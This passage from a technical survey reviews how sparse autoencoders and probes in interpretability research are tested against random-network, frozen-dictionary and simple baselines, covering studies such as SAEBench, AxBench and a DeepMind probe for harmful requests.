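If a layer's input is Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives WDz. The output is therefore a combination of the columns of WD with the same sparse coefficients z. Random weights change the dictionary but not the sparsity. In a transformer, z could simply record which token is present. In that case, an SAE that finds a latent for "tasks" has described the activations correctly.

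A second experiment by Heap and colleagues complicates this reply. They generated data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it and, separately, unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network with one hidden layer. SAEs could represent the original structured data far more sparsely than the original noise at the same accuracy. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that the random network produces fairly sparse output whatever the input. Some of what an SAE finds may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect dominates in transformers.

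Even where the reply is right, it supports only the claim that the information is decodable, which by Pimentel and colleagues' reasoning can hold for an untrained network too. Researchers need more evidence to present latents as something the network has learned or as steps in its computation. In Heap and colleagues' comparison, a random network that received text scored much better than trained layers that received noise. The score evidently depended more on a stable vector for each token than on anything the layers had learned, although the noise was also unlike the inputs the trained layers had received in training.

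Matching the untrained baseline also does not show that a trained network ignores the information being measured, since it may use information that a random network also preserves. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score cannot establish that SAEs capture what trained transformers have learned. They do not claim that SAEs fail to capture it.

### A significance test

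*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond.

The researcher draws B random networks, runs the full analysis on each, and records a score such as probe accuracy. The p-value is

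p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe for tense reaches 84% on the trained network, and the researcher fits new probes to 19 random networks. If none of them reaches 84%, p is 0.05. If one reaches 85% and the rest stay below 84%, p is (1 + 1) / (19 + 1), or 0.10, where each added 1 counts the trained network itself. This is because, if the trained network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it would come first or second a tenth of the time.

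The number of random networks limits how small p can be, however many sentences the researcher tests. Twenty networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and a hundred for one just below 0.01. Zhang and Bowman drew two, so their p-value under this test could not have been lower than 1/3. A gap as wide as the one in chess reconstruction, 0.01 versus 0.85, is convincing without a test, but a gap of a few points is not.

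The paper illustrates the problem with a randomly weighted BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Many correlations between the network's activations and the reviews' sentiment were significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple testing should remove the correlations, but it would not catch effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper uses 100 random networks to look for such effects in three probing tasks.

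Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT, but none differed significantly from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers differed significantly. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, from which a linear probe already explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% by the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones.

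The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probe received each sentence's average activation, from which it could pick up positive and negative words even in a random network, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest gain. The trained network's advantage did grow in the later layers. The paper similarly notes that the other layers contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already available from the token embeddings. The effect of training is the difference between the trained network's score and the random networks' scores, and comparing the trained network with guessing overstates that effect.

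### Which null model answers which question

Randomising all the weights gives one possible null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report which one they used, since different null models suit different questions. The table combines the paper's suggestions with the variants Heap and colleagues tested.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
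| All weights as they were before training | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random weights with the trained matrices' mean and variance | Does it depend on how the weights are arranged, or only on their scale? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | Do the layers add anything to the trained token vectors? |
| A single block of layers with new random weights | Does this block contribute to the result? |
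| A checkpoint from partway through training | Had the structure already appeared by then? |
| Trained layers with noise in place of token embeddings | Does the result depend on each token having a stable vector? |
| A random rotation of the activations | Does it depend on particular axes, such as individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the readout have fitted the labels by chance? |

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. If a probe predicted latitude and longitude much better from a trained network than from one with fully random weights, that would show that training mattered, but the trained embeddings might account for most of the difference. Rotating the activations is a useful baseline for claims about single neurons, but not for claims about linear probes or SAEs. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so a probe or SAE fitted afterwards should do about as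 well as before. To test what the SAE's own training contributes, researchers can keep the trained network and give the SAE a frozen random dictionary.

### Results that pass the test and remain ambiguous

A result that beats every null model may still be one of several that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons for this. The first is underspecification, where many readouts predict the data equally well. It mainly affects probes, SAEs and other predictive methods, and the remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and other causal methods, which can also return plausible circuits and causal alignments for random networks.

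The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X. If a researcher sets either component to zero, the other still reproduces this behaviour. The circuits consisting of A alone and B alone are therefore both perfectly faithful and equally small, so a researcher cannot use faithfulness or simplicity to choose between them.

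Extra interventions on A and B distinguish the candidate circuits. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both components remains. The right interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large network, where backup mechanisms may operate only on some inputs, researchers do not know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates.

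## Random dictionaries and data with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests. The first keeps the trained network and fixes part of the SAE at random values, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained their SAEs in the usual way. If an SAE with random directions scores as well as an ordinary one, the score is not evidence that training the SAE found the network's features. The second test trains an SAE on artificial activations built from features the researchers chose, and then checks how many of them it found.

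### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions f₁ to f₃₂₀₀ in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength, typically close to 1. About 20 features are present at once. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

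The recovery score of a feature is its cosine similarity with the closest direction in the dictionary:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A feature counts as recovered if this exceeds 0.8. The threshold is strict, since the best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues compared recovery with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

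They tested four designs. TopK fixes the number of active latents at k. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so the number can vary from one activation to the next. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. In a second version, some features were far more frequent than others, as is probably true of real features. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

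Training favors common features because the loss is an average over activations. In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent 9% of features therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE can miss that rarer half and lose almost no explained variance.

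Frequency cannot explain the failures in the first version, but interference between active features may contribute. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 active features produce interference of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, along the direction of any other feature. By chance, dozens of absent features then look as strong as a typical present one. This makes it hard for an SAE's encoder, which uses a single matrix multiplication, to identify which features are present. TopK evidently learned the directions anyway. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its hard limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

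### A larger synthetic benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features are correlated, and argue that adding correlations would only make recovery harder. But interference between features is also unusually high in their data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at once. The same estimate puts interference there at about 0.21, less than half as much. Their features are also more realistic in other ways. Some are correlated, and many form trees in which a specific feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the network has features.

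Recovery was far from complete here too. Matryoshka, the best design, reached an F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Logistic probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97, so the activations contained feature information that the SAEs missed. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left out, reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that features overlapped more, these SAEs learned to exploit the overlap, explaining more variance but recovering the features less well.

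Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. TopK was again the best, with an average recovery score of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on k, and Matryoshka was the worst, at 0.31 or 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK, ranked Matryoshka first. The two studies trained their SAEs differently and used different rules to match latents to features, and either difference could explain the reversal. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that recovery percentages from different data, designs and matching rules do not measure a common recovery rate. The 7 to 9% figure therefore describes one demanding setup and is not an estimate for language models.

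An SAE with poor recovery can still have learned useful directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) initialized a slower, classical dictionary-learning method with the directions of trained SAEs, again on synthetic data. From a TopK SAE's directions, the mean correlation with the true features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. From random directions, it started at 0.30 and took about fifty rounds to reach the same level.

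### Three partly random SAEs

For real activations, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, trains as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets directions move, but only as long as their cosine with the starting value stays at 0.8 or above.
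- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder train as usual.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens of text, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents and the Llama SAEs had 131,072.

Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), and their introduction adds explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). All these figures come from layer 12 of Gemma with about 160 active latents, but the baseline is the fully frozen decoder for sparse probing and the soft-frozen decoder for the other three measures. The explained variance figures are for JumpReLU SAEs and the rest are for BatchTopK. The table shows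 how each BatchTopK version did on the measures for which the paper reports averages over three seeds.

| BatchTopK SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

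No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but reconstructs poorly. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but worse on probing, especially with five latents. The soft-frozen decoder's explained variance of 0.79 also leaves almost 50% more error than the trained SAE.

The scores should also be compared with guessing. In sparse probing, a classifier predicts a concept such as sentiment from the best one or five latents, and guessing scores 0.5. With one latent, the frozen decoder's margin over guessing is about 87% of the trained SAE's, and the frozen encoder's is about 62%.

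For causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, which copies the values of selected latents from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Consistent with this, the SAE from one failed run on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a weak result. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the trained SAEs reached only 0.51 to 0.53, so the baselines' similar scores there are uninformative. Shi and colleagues likewise treat layer 12 as the informative comparison.

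Korznikov and colleagues tested 30 differences between trained and restricted SAEs on each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent, and in 20 for causal editing. Each version had only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. "Match" is therefore too strong a word for the results as a whole, although some of the gaps are surprisingly small.

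### How much of a baseline is random

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length one whose cosine with its random start r is 0.8 can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u has length one and is at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r is nearly at right angles to any given feature, so a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature by pointing u towards it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09.

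Korznikov and colleagues use a different calculation to argue that these SAEs cannot align with real features. The chance that a given feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is at most

73,728 × exp(−2304 × 0.8² / 2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

This shows that no latent can point exactly in the feature's direction. A latent could still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, which would fail the recovery threshold in the synthetic test but could be enough to edit a fact.

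They also varied the limit. The table adds the largest learned component each limit allows, and a last row for a frozen decoder with the same kind of random start.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
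| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95, even though reconstruction gets worse. But the last row suggests that a small amount of learning in the directions matters a great deal for editing. Most of the ability to edit facts is present with a learned component of at most 0.31, and most of it disappears without any learned component. Probing shows no such pattern, and the frozen decoder does slightly better at it than the soft-frozen ones.

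This is probably because probing depends only on when latents are active. The encoder determines that, and both decoder baselines leave it free to learn. At this size it has about 170 million weights. Shi and colleagues point out that whatever a baseline leaves unfrozen still receives training, so none of the three removes all learning. Which baseline is the most suitable null model depends on the test:

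- Probing and automated interpretability scores depend on when latents are active, so the frozen encoder is the closest to a null model. It reaches 0.64 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents have an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average is 0.90.
- Causal editing also depends on the directions that latents add, so the frozen decoder is the better choice. It scores 0.55, against 0.72.

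The trained SAE clearly does better on these comparisons. The SAE with a frozen encoder still scores 0.64, well above chance, even though its latents respond to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to dictionary size, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will line up with a concept by luck.

They allowed small movements because one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, against 86% at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved. They hypothesize that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to their random starting values, which they call lazy training, but they measured the directions only during the first tenth of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* gives the hypothesis some support. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to have converged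 while SAEs from different random seeds had directions hardly more alike than those of random dictionaries. Random dictionaries fail this kind of seed-matching test by construction.

### Other studies with random dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had already tested frozen decoders in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They trained SAEs on GPT-2's activations for the kind of prompt that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. To test control, they changed a detail of the prompt, such as Mary's name, and recorded the activations for both versions. They then removed and added a few latents to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second, and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly. SAEs with frozen decoders did much worse than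 ordinary SAEs trained on the same prompts, but about as well as SAEs trained on general web text, which is the usual training data. However, Makelov and colleagues had not tuned the web-text SAEs thoroughly.

This test is probably more demanding than RAVEL because it limits the number of latents that can be edited, whereas RAVEL trains a mask to select which latents to copy. Makelov and colleagues observe that editing is trivial if an activation is a dense sum of random directions and the researcher may change many of them. With about 320 active latents, the soft-frozen decoder's RAVEL score rose to 0.78, higher than the trained SAE's.

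In later studies that include a random dictionary, the outcome depends on the task. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of vectors that describe each pixel of the Earth's surface. On AlphaEarth, a frozen decoder with 16 of its 1,024 random directions active explained 78% of the variance. The first 16 principal components, the fixed directions that capture the most variance, explained 70%. The frozen decoder did better because it can use a different 16 directions for each pixel. But trained SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than the frozen decoder at every level of sparsity. On Tessera, they explained 91.6% of the variance, against 53% for the frozen decoder.

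*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAEs to match related items in formal mathematics, code and other symbolic data. As a control, it replaced the whole encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. Before running the control, the researchers committed to keeping the claim in their title only if the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tasks. It was ahead in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. A rule like this is easy to adopt and prevents researchers from deciding afterwards how small a gap counts as a success.

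Sparse probing, by contrast, may require little SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary from the matrix that Gemma 3-4B uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The dictionary kept 92 to 100% of a trained SAE's margin over guessing. It required no SAE training, though it isn't random, because training the language model shaped that matrix.

### Checking the scores against known features

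Data with planted features can also show whether a popular score tracks recovery. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, in part by using 35 SAEs trained on the benchmark with 16,384 features. Sparse probing did fairly well, with a rank correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 in most versions of the test between its score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. As a control, Chanin also probed for features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, and the correlation was weak or negative. But the score saturates, since with 16 latents, probes on almost every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

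Another SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal, failed the audit. It trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, then measures how much ablating the latents for the unwanted concept reduces the resulting bias. Chanin included an artificial SAE with 4,096 of the true directions and exactly the right activations. The test ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so Chanin could not compare them with known features. Nobody yet knows how well these two tests track recovery of true features, and they are the tests on which the soft-frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE.

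Chanin also measured how much scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one latent on the Gemma layer that Korznikov and colleagues used, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The reported gap of 0.69 against 0.72 is smaller, so a single run of each SAE could not have established it.

### What frozen dictionaries share with control tasks

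Control tasks and frozen dictionaries both measure the score a readout can get without the structure it is supposed to have found. A researcher could even define a counterpart to selectivity:

gain from learned directions = score of the trained SAE − score of the frozen SAE

A control task removes the real labels, while a frozen dictionary keeps them and restricts the readout. A high score for a frozen dictionary therefore shows that the test does not require learned directions, or learned activation patterns if the encoder is frozen. The concept can still be real and decodable in either case. Testing whether a search through 73,728 latents would also find a good match for arbitrary labels requires shuffling the labels as well.

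Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and interpret the gap separately for each measure. Their headline figures would be easier to interpret if they followed the last recommendation and named the baseline next to each number.

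## Comparing dictionary features with simple methods

A frozen dictionary shows how well an SAE can score without learning its directions. Researchers also need to know whether a much simpler method would score as well without an SAE. Probing researchers often compared a probe's accuracy only with guessing or with always choosing the most common label. Almost any method beats these baselines, including methods that never use the network under study.

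Comparing a probe only with chance can be misleading. Conneau and colleagues' probe on a translation encoder identified the main verb's tense in 89.5% of sentences, almost 40 points better than guessing between two tenses, but only 0.4 points better than a probe on the average of the encoder's input word vectors. Sometimes the gain is real but smaller than it looks. Zhang and Bowman's probe on a trained language model made about two thirds fewer errors than giving every word its most frequent tag.

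A researcher can check whether an SAE result requires the network at all by trying to reproduce it using word counts from the text. They can also check whether the result requires the SAE's dictionary by fitting an ordinary probe to the same activations.

### Probing with and without a dictionary

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes in the training data. For the ordinary probes, they applied five standard methods to the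 raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks, but they could make a concept easier to learn. An ordinary linear probe on this model fits 3,584 weights, while an SAE probe fits at most 128. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAE probes to do best where an ordinary probe's weights are hard to learn, and they tested four such conditions.

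Their scoring rule imitates a practitioner with several methods to choose from. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates:

gain = test AUC of the best method, SAE probes included − test AUC of the best method, SAE probes excluded

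The gain can be negative, because an SAE probe may do best on the validation data and then do worse on the test data. Under label noise and covariate shift (a change in the kind of text between training and testing), the validation data do not resemble the test data, so those experiments compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
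|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly negative gain |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Eight test sets with altered text, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

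The rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when data was ample, and for up to 40 under the harder conditions. SAE probes therefore often looked best on the validation data, but choosing them did not improve the average test score.

One shifted task is to detect the phrase "living room". A latent described as identifying "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it is not active on the French phrase at all. Its description fits English text, but the latent does not represent the concept in general. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the lower AUCs under shift. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two shifted tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it.

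### How better baselines reversed the conclusion

Members of the same team had earlier reported the opposite. In a first version of the project, with about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. The probes did so even more often when many training labels were wrong. The researchers called them a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. But these percentages don't show how far the probes fell behind when they did worse than the baselines, and the gaps were widest when there were few examples. The researchers had also used test scores to pick both the SAE and the best baseline, which a practitioner cannot do.

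Another apparent advantage depended on how the probes combined information from different tokens. Researchers at Anthropic had found in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each latent's maximum over all tokens of the prompt, and for the baseline they took the maximum of each raw dimension. A latent's maximum indicates whether a feature occurred anywhere in the prompt. A single raw dimension usually has no such meaning, so its maximum is a poor summary. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline with two learned vectors, q and v:

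score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = softmax_t(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what information the probe extracts from it. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could use every token and the baselines could not. Once the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of those wins had come from giving only the SAE probes access to every token.

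The latents also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets. CoLA is a collection of sentences that linguists have labelled as acceptable or not. One latent is active on ungrammatical text, and it often seemed to be right where it contradicted the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But logistic regression flagged the same kind of sentence. The latent was still clearly more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a single latent has little capacity to fit wrong labels. Since the two methods had about the same overall accuracy, the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues write that proper baselines overturned their own early conclusions, which had favoured SAEs.

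### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task with a direct safety use. They trained probes to recognise when a user of Gemma 2's chat version wants something harmful. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing, to some harmful requests. They made others innocent by adding instructions, such as asking only how many words the request contains. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from the training data.

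They expected sparse probes to cope better with this change, because a probe limited to a few latents has less opportunity to learn incidental cues. Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new data. The best single latent scored lower, and probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

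The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because an SAE helped the team clean the data used to train the linear probe. While inspecting the best latents, the team noticed one that activated on question marks and realised that only the harmless training requests contained questions. They removed this and other formatting cues from the data, which also kept the linear probe from relying on them. They think they could have found the cues without an SAE, given more time.

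Smith and colleagues could not determine why the SAE probes did worse. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the linear probe combines many concepts. Or the model may have such a concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. The team made SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' negative findings, but did not claim that SAEs are useless.

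### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering (changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept). It used two layers in each of two Gemma models and 500 concepts per layer, taken from published descriptions of SAE latents. Each supervised method received 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The test texts included hard negatives that use a related word in a different sense.

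One of the simplest methods is difference-in-means. It averages the activations h from texts with the concept and from texts without it, and subtracts:

w = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

The researcher detects the concept by computing h · w and steers by replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. A language model then gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

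| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

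Much of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the descriptions. Using the training examples to choose a latent raised the SAE's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a much better detector than the latent whose description named the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to miss abstract concepts. But word counts, which don't require a neural network, reached an AUC of 0.914.

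The word-count method's margin over guessing is 94% of the margin for difference-in-means, which also makes the other detection scores less impressive. One likely reason it does so well is that a separate language model wrote the positive examples, while the ordinary negatives came from the Gemma model under study. A supervised method could therefore score well partly by recognising which model wrote a text. An SAE latent chosen by its description could not learn that difference, so the benchmark may overstate the latent's disadvantage.

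Steering does not have this problem, but SAEs still steered much worse than prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting is a demanding comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means also steered better than the SAE, though by a smaller margin. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well may not change the output as intended.

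Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Better descriptions therefore matter for steering too. However, they tested only concepts for which the method had already found a good latent, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The method also needs labelled data, so it loses part of what makes SAEs attractive.

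### Whether better reconstruction brings better detection

Developers of SAEs mostly try to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench* to test whether this also improves results that users care about, and applied its eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly, by storing each as its own direction, and still explain nothing.

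SAEBench measures concept detection with sparse probing and a test for feature absorption, a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can use one fewer active latent for pigs by having its "pig" latent also supply the "mammal" direction. The "mammal" latent then responds to mammals other than pigs. A researcher who reads its top examples would probably call it a mammal detector without noticing that it misses pigs.

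Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but did best on sparse probing, absorption and several measures of whether latents keep concepts separate. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on their own tasks. Newer designs did slightly better with ample data, but the trend was not statistically significant. The two studies' results are compatible because a design can concentrate a concept in one latent without helping a probe that may use 16 latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues note that baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, which they kept so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria.

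Chanin's audit explains part of the difficulty in ranking designs. When the SAEs differed greatly, the tests tended to agree on which was better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08, so a win on one test hardly predicted a win on another. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Using one latent, it can detect a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs in a single run, which is much smaller than the original five-dataset version can detect.

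Later dictionary methods have not clearly improved results on these tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a new training objective with the usual one on a small model, using two SAEs with almost equal reconstruction and sparsity. With five latents, the new SAE scored 0.001 to 0.007 AUC lower for all ten probe seeds. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) is meant to find the same concepts in every training run, and it scores close to the strongest SAEs. Neither result suggests that better training has overcome the disadvantage of dictionary features against ordinary probes.

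### Whether detection is the right test

These comparisons measure only how well a method decodes a concept the researcher has chosen, so an SAE could do worse in all of them and still have found units that the network uses. Discussing the DeepMind results, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents might not give better sparse probes. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise accept that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little.

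Another commenter observed that the model's concept may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. A latent for the model's version of "harmful" would then score worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels, even though it describes the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. In the exchange with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. This is a reasonable argument against using SAEs as harm detectors, but it is weaker evidence about what the network represents, because the linear probe was trained on labels that specified the concept.

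### Discovering unknown concepts

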